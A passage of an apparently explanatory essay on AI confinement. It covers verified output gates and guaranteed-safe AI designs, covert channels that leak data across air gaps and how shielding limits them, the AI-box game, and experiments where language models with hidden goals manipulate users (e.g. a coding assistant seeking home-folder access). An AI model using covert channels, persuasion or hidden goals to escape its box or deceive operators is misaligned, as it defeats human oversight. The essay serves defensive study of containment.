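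Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to allow everything harmless and stop everything harmful, but they say that in practice people will have to accept some small rate of error. All of those errors could be false alarms. A checker that approves only programs with a valid proof of harmlessness would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if the proofs rest on a correct description of the world.

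The theorem is also about predicting harm rather than cutting channels. Step 3 of the proof relies on isolation, since T is harmless only because it cannot reach anything. If the builders isolated HaltHarm as completely as T, its harmful routine would have no effect either. The theorem therefore does not show that isolation will fail. It matters when someone must decide which of the AI's outputs to let out of the box.

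Real computers also have limited memory, while Turing's argument is about programs that can use an unlimited amount. A checker could in principle run a closed program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it would loop forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the check could take far longer than anyone can wait.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding the problem by building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) grants that this makes it possible to certify one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. However, no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a certified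 property will survive the next change. Builders could refuse any change that lacks a new proof, but Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices because the system can then no longer change itself freely.

### A port that nothing can write to

Suppose the drug group's computer has a screen and a network port, and the AI may run any program it likes. No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever write to the port. The proof is the same as before, with "write to the port" in place of the harmful routine. But the group does not need such a checker if it puts a small gate between the AI's programs and the hardware:

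1. Wait for a request to write some data somewhere.
2. If the request names the screen, display the data.
3. Otherwise, discard the request.
4. Go back to step 1.

Only step 2 writes anything, and it writes to the screen. If every request has to pass through the gate, no program can write to the port, even one whose behaviour nobody can predict. The group can establish this by reading four lines, without knowing anything about the AI.

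For the gate to guarantee that the AI never harms anyone, step 2 would have to become "if displaying the data will harm nobody, display it". The gate can detect a request to write to the port without predicting what happens next, but whether a recipe is harmful depends on who reads it, what they make and what the compound does in a patient's body. Because the gate can't determine these things, the group can guarantee harmlessness this way only by discarding all the data.

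In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) built a full-scale version of the first gate. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework that passes a language model's chosen actions to other software. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action. They first show that an abstract model of the framework obeys the safety policy whatever sequence of actions it receives, and then that every step of the real framework matches a step the abstract model permits. By induction, the real framework also obeys the policy, however capable or hostile the AI is. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked the proof.

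The guarantee can cover actions such as sending data over the network, deleting files or moving money. It depends on every outside effect passing through the verified interface. Faults in the operating system or hardware could let effects bypass that interface, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding an ordinary sandbox underneath. They also exclude truthfulness and deception from the guarantee, since these depend on what the AI's words mean. The AI could still give the operator bad advice in a permitted message.

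### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose requiring proofs for far more than one interface. Powerful hardware would refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets a set of safety requirements. An AI could write both the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. The undecidability theorem does not prevent this, because the hardware does not have to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. It only checks the proof supplied with the program, and rejects the program if that proof is missing or wrong.

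Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same rule to physical equipment. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it by drone. The design software would not produce anything without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof too. They are wary of leaving such decisions to small groups of people, whom an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail.

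Some researchers argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that only a proof can establish that an AI is harmless. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some situation that the axioms allow must violate it, and a powerful AI may find that situation. The argument is sound for a computer that the axioms describe completely, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It is weaker for the outside world, because axioms about people would be incomplete and would allow many situations that could never really happen. A missing proof might then reflect a gap in the axioms rather than a danger.

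Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the programs people end up running will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that hand-checkable code will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools.

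### World-model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying what the AI produces, to avoid having to verify a very large network. The paper describes a family of designs with three parts. The world-model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world-model. The AI then cannot act on the world directly, because each output must first pass the verifier.

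For the drug group, the world-model would describe what molecules do in the human body. The specification might allow at most one serious injury per 10,000 patients. The AI would supply a molecule with a proof that it meets this limit, and the recipe would reach the operator only if the verifier accepted the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For world-models, the lowest grade is having none. Simulators whose workings nobody understands rank higher, followed by causal models that experts have fully audited and models derived from the laws of physics. The top grade is for properties that hold in every possible world and so need no world-model. The port nearly meets this standard, but it relies on assumptions about the hardware.

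The guarantee can be no better than the world-model. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. An AI that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this gives about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. Somebody has to find out what ε is before using the calculation. Martinez Suñe, replying to a critique by Andrew Dickson, stressed that the approach promises a measurable limit on risk and does not depend on a failure rate of zero.

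### People in the world-model

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that the three-part design only shifts the problem to showing that the world-model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a DNA synthesiser's products are safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that can only be learned by observation.

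People's choices are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead that the world-model include a set of things each person might do, without indicating which are likely. The verifier then has to confirm that the outcome is acceptable in every case.

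This works well when a machine limits what people can do. Suppose an operator can set a valve anywhere from 0 to 10, and the pipe can withstand the pressure at every setting. The verifier can prove that the pipe will not burst without knowing anything about the operator's character. But an operator who reads a drug recipe could do many things, including releasing a toxic compound. If the proof must cover everything she is physically able to do, almost no output will pass. If it leaves out the worst actions, somebody has to show that nothing the AI writes could lead her to take them, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

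A commenter raised this difficulty with one of the paper's authors under the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which presents the approach as suited to AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. The commenter asked how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set of possible behaviours that is sure to include the real one. The commenter also asked how much valuable work could be done if the solution was to use such systems only where people can verify that an answer is correct and unique.

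Testing cannot easily validate a model of people either, because they may change their behaviour once the AI is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. A car might drive a million miles safely, but human drivers could start to treat such cars more aggressively once they were used to them. Even the physical part of a world-model could fail. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories.

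Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if accurate prediction were possible. However, the AI would need to predict only the course of its own plan, while the verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge could also be in a form that no person can inspect.

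### Narrow domains

The better reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world-model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and many useful specifications do not mention people's beliefs or choices. Their examples are computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

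The last of these avoids most of Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Proving that a synthesiser will never make anything on a list of known pathogens mainly requires comparing sequences, whereas proving that a sequence is safe for humans would require a model of human biology. The narrower property gives real protection, but the synthesiser would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list. Like a narrow boundary, it leaves new threats to other safeguards.

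### The programme in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but notes that world-models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn their own world-models. An agent would improve its model's predictions through experience while building a simpler, symbolic version of the model for a verifier to analyse. The proposal is a research agenda, building on methods that can already measure how far some learned models differ from the environment they simplify.

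The largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that started in 2024 and ends in 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, its director at the time, says the programme dropped a plan to fund a team to train specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

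By May 2026 the programme had a new director and new plans. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training AI into tools for modelling and verification, to widen their scope and build them faster. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This choice has some precedent in an earlier American military programme, in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people aboard.

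Finding proofs used to be hard enough to limit the whole field, but it is getting easier. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification and proof for PocketFlow, and took precautions against specifications that would be true whatever the code did. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mostly need to check the specifications and the assumptions behind them. One of those assumptions would be a model of how people behave, and writing proofs faster doesn't make that model more accurate.

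The programme still hopes to reach such models eventually. Ammann lists clinical trials, epidemics and the economy among the later applications. When the causes in a scientific model are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether the model is consistent rather than correct. A model of an epidemic could pass that check and still be wrong about how many people will stay at home.

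## Laboratory evidence that isolated hardware still sends and receives signals

A proof about a computer's ports, or about BoMAI's sealed room, holds only if the hardware has no important effects that its description leaves out. Researchers have built circuits that turned out to depend on such effects. Others have measured how much information can cross an air gap.

### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a computer at the University of Sussex designed by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and software could change what each cell did and how the cells were connected. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally use a clock or external timing components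 for this, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the faster tone repeats only every tenth of a millisecond, so many people thought the task impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit by how much its output differed between the two tones. It then combined and randomly altered the better strings to make the next 50. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

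Thompson tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing the outputs of as many as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Fixing the output of one such cell badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed.

Designers of digital chips assume that cells affect each other only through the wires between them, and that every voltage counts as either 0 or 1. Thompson deliberately imposed neither assumption on the search. He suspected that the unconnected cells acted through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

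The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was hotter or colder. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

Thompson's experiment shows that a complete wiring diagram can omit an influence the circuit relies on. He thought this influence was very local, between neighbouring cells, so the experiment is not evidence that anything left the chip.

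### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a case in which the influence came from outside the circuit board. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. The researchers tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

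Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits that did not oscillate steadily still scored well because they amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were stable enough over the two-millisecond measuring period. The board's printed tracks acted as an aerial. The scoring rule was based on the assumption that a steady output would come from an oscillator, so it could not distinguish signals a circuit generated from signals it picked up.

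Other circuits depended on different equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Simulated versions of the oscillators failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio either, since it contains only the influences its programmers chose to include.

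Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research. They conclude that anything able to influence an optimiser's objective can become part of its environment, including wiring, stray signals and people. In this case, the PCs affected the circuit although nobody had listed them as part of its environment. The paper's conclusion supports the broad definition of an environment that the wide-boundary claim relies on.

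An AI on an ordinary computer can choose what the machine computes but, unlike evolution in these experiments, cannot rewire the transistors. Ordinary chips use clocks and clear voltage levels to ignore small disturbances. In another article, Bird says the radio was possible only because the experimenters had relaxed many of the usual engineering constraints. Evolution also had constant feedback, because Thompson's computer ran and scored about 250,000 tests on the physical chip. An AI trying to signal out of its box would not learn which attempts had worked unless something outside responded. But it could use its knowledge of physics to plan a signal, which evolution could not do.

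### How much information crosses an air gap

Security researchers have directly measured signals leaving isolated hardware. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) reports a channel that uses changes in a computer's USB power. It carried between 0.2 and 1 bit per second to an attached phone or to someone watching an attached device. A radio receiver also detected the signal when its antenna touched the cable. The paper lists earlier channels, as does *LED-it-GO* (2017), which measured signals from a hard drive's indicator light.

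| Medium | Reported rate | Reported reach | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | 40 cm | *LED-it-GO* |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit per second | Attached phone, or line of sight | Choi and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | Up to 5 bits per second | A nearby phone | Choi and colleagues |
| Sound | Under 100 bits per second | About 15 m | *LED-it-GO* |
| Mains current | 10–1,000 bits per second | Along power wiring | Choi and colleagues |
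| Hard-drive light | Up to 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | *LED-it-GO* |
| Radio | 1–4,800 bits per second | About 5–10 m | *LED-it-GO* |

These figures are rough. *LED-it-GO* lists the fastest radio channel at 4,800 bits per second, while Choi and colleagues list it at 160 to 640.

Even the slow channels can carry a short secret. Sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about four minutes at 1 bit per second, or 32 hours at 8 bits per hour. But a large AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, might fill a terabyte, which would take about 53 years to send at 4,800 bits per second. An AI could therefore leak a password or a brief instruction through such channels much more easily than it could send out a copy of itself.

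### The missing receiver

Most of these studies assume that the isolated computer has malicious software on it and that someone has set up a receiver. Choi and colleagues assume that the software has administrator rights and that a phone, radio or observer is in place to pick up the signal. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) also notes that two of the fastest optical channels require the attacker's code on the target machine.

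A boxed AI is already running on the machine, so it meets part of the first condition, although a good sandbox would deny it administrator rights. But it cannot supply the receiver. The operator's phone, for example, will not decode small changes in temperature or magnetic field unless someone has installed software to do it. The AI would therefore need an accomplice, an eavesdropper who was already listening, or another AI outside with access to a suitable sensor. Two copies of the same model might choose the same signaling code without communicating, which would give them the shared knowledge that Schroeder de Witt's argument requires, but the measured data rates are not evidence of whether they could.

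An eavesdropper can pick up signals from a computer without using malicious software. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected radiation from a graphics processor running a language model. They did so from 100 cm away, through glass, and describe this part of their work as exploratory. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports that electromagnetic emissions from a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, running a small language model revealed information to someone nearby about the user's prompt and the text the model was producing.

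These results matter for confinement because the model's ordinary work produces the signal. An AI that suspected someone was listening could send them a message through its choice of words, and removing its administrator rights would not prevent this. The group would have to weaken the signal or keep listeners away.

### Shielding, distance and noise

Engineers have worked on this problem since the Second World War. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a memo from the US Congressional Research Service, describes how engineers at Bell Labs noticed that an encrypting teletypewriter was affecting a distant oscilloscope. They could read the unencrypted text from the oscilloscope. TEMPEST is the US government's code name for this type of leak. The main defences against it have been to keep listeners at a distance, shield the equipment or room, run many devices at once to mask the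 signals from any one of them, and filter the emissions or add noise to them.

A formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948 shows how these defences work together. For a signal in random noise, the most information a channel can reliably carry, in bits per second, is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise. Suppose the drug computer emits a radio signal with a W of 1,000, and a listener one metre away receives it exactly as strongly as the noise. The channel can then carry 1,000 bits per second. Shielding that cuts the signal's power by a factor of a million reduces this to about 125 bits per day, so a 256-bit key would take two days.

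Distance weakens the signal further. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener at 100 metres receives one ten-thousandth of the power that one at 1 metre does. Transmitting the key would now take about 56 years. Raising the noise by some factor has the same effect as weakening the signal by that factor. Limiting the computer's power draw also limits the signal, because the computer cannot keep radiating more energy than it receives. Putting the power supply inside the shield, as in BoMAI's room, also removes the mains cable as a path out.

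None of these measures reduces a channel's capacity to zero, but a channel that takes decades to transmit a key is of little use.

The standards for emission security aim for a similar result, though most of their technical details are secret. NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* lists three levels of certification, from the highest containment of signals to the least. According to the trade site Test & Measurement Tips, the tests cover distances of 1, 20 and 100 metres. The objective, according to a U.S. Air Force instruction, is to keep revealing emissions "within an inspectable space". Signals may leave the machine if they fade before leaving an area that guards can search for receivers, so this approach deals with the receiver as well as the sender.

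*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies such measures to AI data centres that the most capable governments might attack. The draft calls for radio shielding, conditioned power, shielded racks for the most sensitive systems and a ban on wireless devices. It also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area holding the model's weights. This limit would protect large files much better than short secrets. At a million bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, but a 256-bit key would take less than a thousandth of a second. The draft counts misaligned AI as an insider threat and says that defences against governments would also help against it, but includes no measures specific to misaligned AI.

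Few data centres outside secret government work are likely to have such protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions except in classified settings. Jaikaran and Benson say one reason the need has not been more urgent is that attackers can usually get the data directly through ordinary hacking. But an AI behind an air gap has no network to hack through, so it would have more reason than a human attacker to try the slow channels. Jaikaran and Benson also say that less is known about how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real conditions.

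### Known and unknown channels

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) measures containment by the number of bits that can cross a boundary in a given period. An air gap is meant to keep that number at zero, but the catalogued covert channels raise it. Builders can measure each known channel, cap it and add up the remaining capacity.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, take this approach to a data centre's network traffic. Their proposed device would change the timing of messages and rewrite the parts of each one that could hide information. It is meant to stop people from hiding significant amounts of information, which is easier than stopping every bit. It relies on someone else to search the building for secret transmitters.

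Nobody can include an unknown channel in the total, because its rate hasn't been measured. But some defences work against a whole medium, including sources nobody has identified. A conducting shield weakens radio waves whether they come from a USB cable or a processor, so a shielded room built ten years ago would have weakened the radio signal that Choi and colleagues found in 2026.

Researchers also seem to find new media more slowly than new sources. *SmartAttack* (2025) describes earlier channels that used electromagnetic waves, light, magnetism, vibration and heat. Choi and colleagues add electrical signals to that list, and they discovered a new source in known media. This gives some reason to expect that the next discovery will also be a new source in known media. Even for known media, though, a shield can have gaps around doors, air ducts and cables, and ordinary conducting shields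 do little against slowly changing magnetic fields.

Testing is also limited because it shows only how strong a computer's emissions are for the programs that were run. An AI could look for computations that produce stronger ones. Engineers can run programs designed to produce the strongest possible emissions, but they cannot be sure that no other program would exceed them. For the drug computer, the group could publish a measured limit for radio, sound, light, heat and mains current, together with the programs used in the tests, but it could only guess at a figure for any channel that nobody had thought to measure.

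## Trials of whether an AI can win over the people around it

Shielding a computer does not stop an AI on it from influencing the operator who reads its screen. Since 2002, people have tried to find out how far an AI could influence someone in that position, first with a role-playing game and more recently with experiments in which language models try to change people's minds.

### The AI-box game

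Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a game for people who thought that a superhuman AI would be safe in sealed hardware because its keeper could always refuse to release it. He would play the AI and the other person would play the "gatekeeper" in a private text chat of at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July, when Yudkowsky had offered $20.

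Yudkowsky then wrote rules for anyone repeating the test. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or threaten real harm. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words by mistake does not count.

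Some of the rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and cannot consult real friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test inside the story, so the gatekeeper cannot report that a supposed cancer cure killed the patients.

Under another rule, the AI player does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. The game therefore leaves much of the wide-boundary claim untested, including the case of Alice, who loyally builds something she does not understand. Even if every gatekeeper won every game, the drug group would not know whether its operator could safely take a recipe to the laboratory.

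### Wins, losses and missing records

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he mentions one win and none of the losses.

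The longest series of games is the least well documented. According to LessWrong, the forum where many of the players met, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. The forum's entry on boxing reports that he and Yudkowsky won many of their games but not all, and gives no count of Corwin's wins.

In 2013, a player called Tuxedage won once and lost three times as the AI. The win was against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and a third person read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage advised future gatekeepers that they should win by default and called any exception a statistical anomaly. The other win in the title was one Tuxedage had as a gatekeeper.

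Two of the losses came soon afterwards, in games that cost the gatekeeper $300, plus another $450 if the AI won. Tuxedage reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that one game lasted two and a half hours and the other five. Beforehand, one gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 2% and the other at less than 1%. After winning, one estimated that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% of the time, and the other said 90%. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with a record of one win in four. Tuxedage wondered whether the gatekeepers were impressed partly because they had paid to play.

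Other AI players have published accounts of losing, including *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*. An AI player won a later game, with no money at stake, against the gatekeeper datawitch, who describes it in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The two players lived together and typed from separate rooms. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible but gave in after about four hours.

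### What a game with a secret transcript can show

The winning arguments are mostly unknown because the rules forbid either player from revealing them without the other's consent. Yudkowsky didn't want readers to see one argument and conclude that it would never have worked on them. This is a fair worry, since an AI player would choose a different argument for a different person. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI.

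A gatekeeper in a trial might release the AI to encourage people to take AI safety seriously, a reason that someone guarding a real and possibly hostile AI would not have. In the discussion under datawitch's account, one reader suggested that a trusted third party read each log and answer only a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. The SoundLogic game had a more limited check, which established that the players kept to the rules but not why the gatekeeper yielded.

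Yudkowsky's two expensive losses are some evidence against the suspicion that he arranged his wins in advance. They also suggest that he had no method that worked on everyone. He may have lost because people resist harder when thousands of dollars are at stake. But he also thought that the later gatekeepers, unlike the early ones, were curious and not really convinced that no AI could persuade them. There were too few games to tell the two explanations apart.

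If the players reported them honestly, the games refute the claim that no firmly resolved person would ever give in to words on a screen. But they are no use for estimating how often it would happen. Yudkowsky won three of his five games, which would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were not, and a gatekeeper who wins after two uneventful hours has little reason to write about it. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

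It is also unclear whether the game overstates or understates how easily a real AI could talk its way out. The gatekeepers knew that releasing a human player would harm nobody, which made it easier to give in. But a real AI might be far more capable than any human player and could have months instead of hours. At least one gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out still supported boxing afterwards, so that person was not persuaded by a general argument against it.

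### Language models with a hidden goal

Language models can now play the AI in the box game. In one rerun, however, a Claude model played the human investigator, so the result is a poor guide to how a person would behave.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) ran a closer equivalent with real people in *LLM Wardens*. They asked 120 people recruited online to make decisions with the help of an AI that had a hidden goal in half of the conversations. In one scenario, a coding assistant helping to set up a website secretly tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. In others, the AI tried to get people to hire the weaker of two candidates, present a riskier business plan or buy a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

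The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time. This figure overstates its influence, because some people would have made the same choice without it. For example, someone choosing at random between two job candidates would pick the weaker one half the time.

The file-access scenario resembles confinement more than the box game does in one respect. The dangerous permission came up while users were answering routine questions about a website, not while they were debating whether to free an AI. However, the users had no security training and no employer's rule to break, and the folder was part of a made-up scenario.

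Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which a weaker language model played the user. Across 14 scenarios, capable models with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time. The human trials covered only four of those scenarios, so the human and simulated results are not directly comparable. Still, the difference between them is a reason not to assume that human operators will resist an AI as well as simulated ones do.

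### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have run much larger experiments on whether an AI can change what people think. The best ones compare the AI with people who have good reasons to try hard to persuade.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 1,242 people took part, some as quiz takers and some as persuaders. The human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was sometimes wrong. Other quiz takers faced the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. When the promoted answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

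The quiz takers were more like an operator than most experimental subjects are, because they knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and they lost money by choosing wrong answers. As in the hidden-goal experiment, though, some would have chosen the wrong answer without being persuaded. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

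The largest experiments looked at what makes a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than making a model larger or telling it about the person it was talking to. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

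Studies differ on whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 argued more persuasively about politics when given facts about the other person, such as age and background. In the hidden-goal experiment, giving the AI a personality profile of the user made no significant difference in any scenario, though with 120 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The drug group could easily hide the operator's identity from the AI, but doing so may not protect it much.

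### Against debaters and canvassers

An operator might be better at arguing than the average person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a person. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

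The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most returned for a second experiment after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The table shows, in percentage points, each group's effect relative to the control group and how much further the AI moved people.

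| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

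Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

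When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with an AI seems unlikely to change an operator's opinion for long. But an operator who reads an AI's answers every working day would not have months between conversations for the effect to fade.

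False beliefs can also respond to correction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, but later corrections reversed the increase. To correct an operator, someone would have to know that the AI had misled her and what the truth was.

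### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these participants was a trained employee deciding whether to break a security rule. They were paid to chat and lost nothing by agreeing with the AI. Suppose the operator of the drug computer rates her agreement with "this AI should have a network connection" at 5 out of 100, and would connect it only if she reached 90. A shift of 13 points would take her to 18, and she still wouldn't connect it. To do so, she would also have to go against her training, risk losing her job and perhaps get into a locked cabinet.

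But averages can hide large changes in a few people, and an AI may need to win over only one operator. The 48% of opponents who changed sides did cross a threshold, though it was only the middle of a scale. An experiment with a few thousand people who have nothing at stake cannot show how many trained operators would cross a much higher threshold.

People sometimes act after a short conversation with an AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their real name and email address. Compared with a control group that talked to an AI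 about a neutral topic, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

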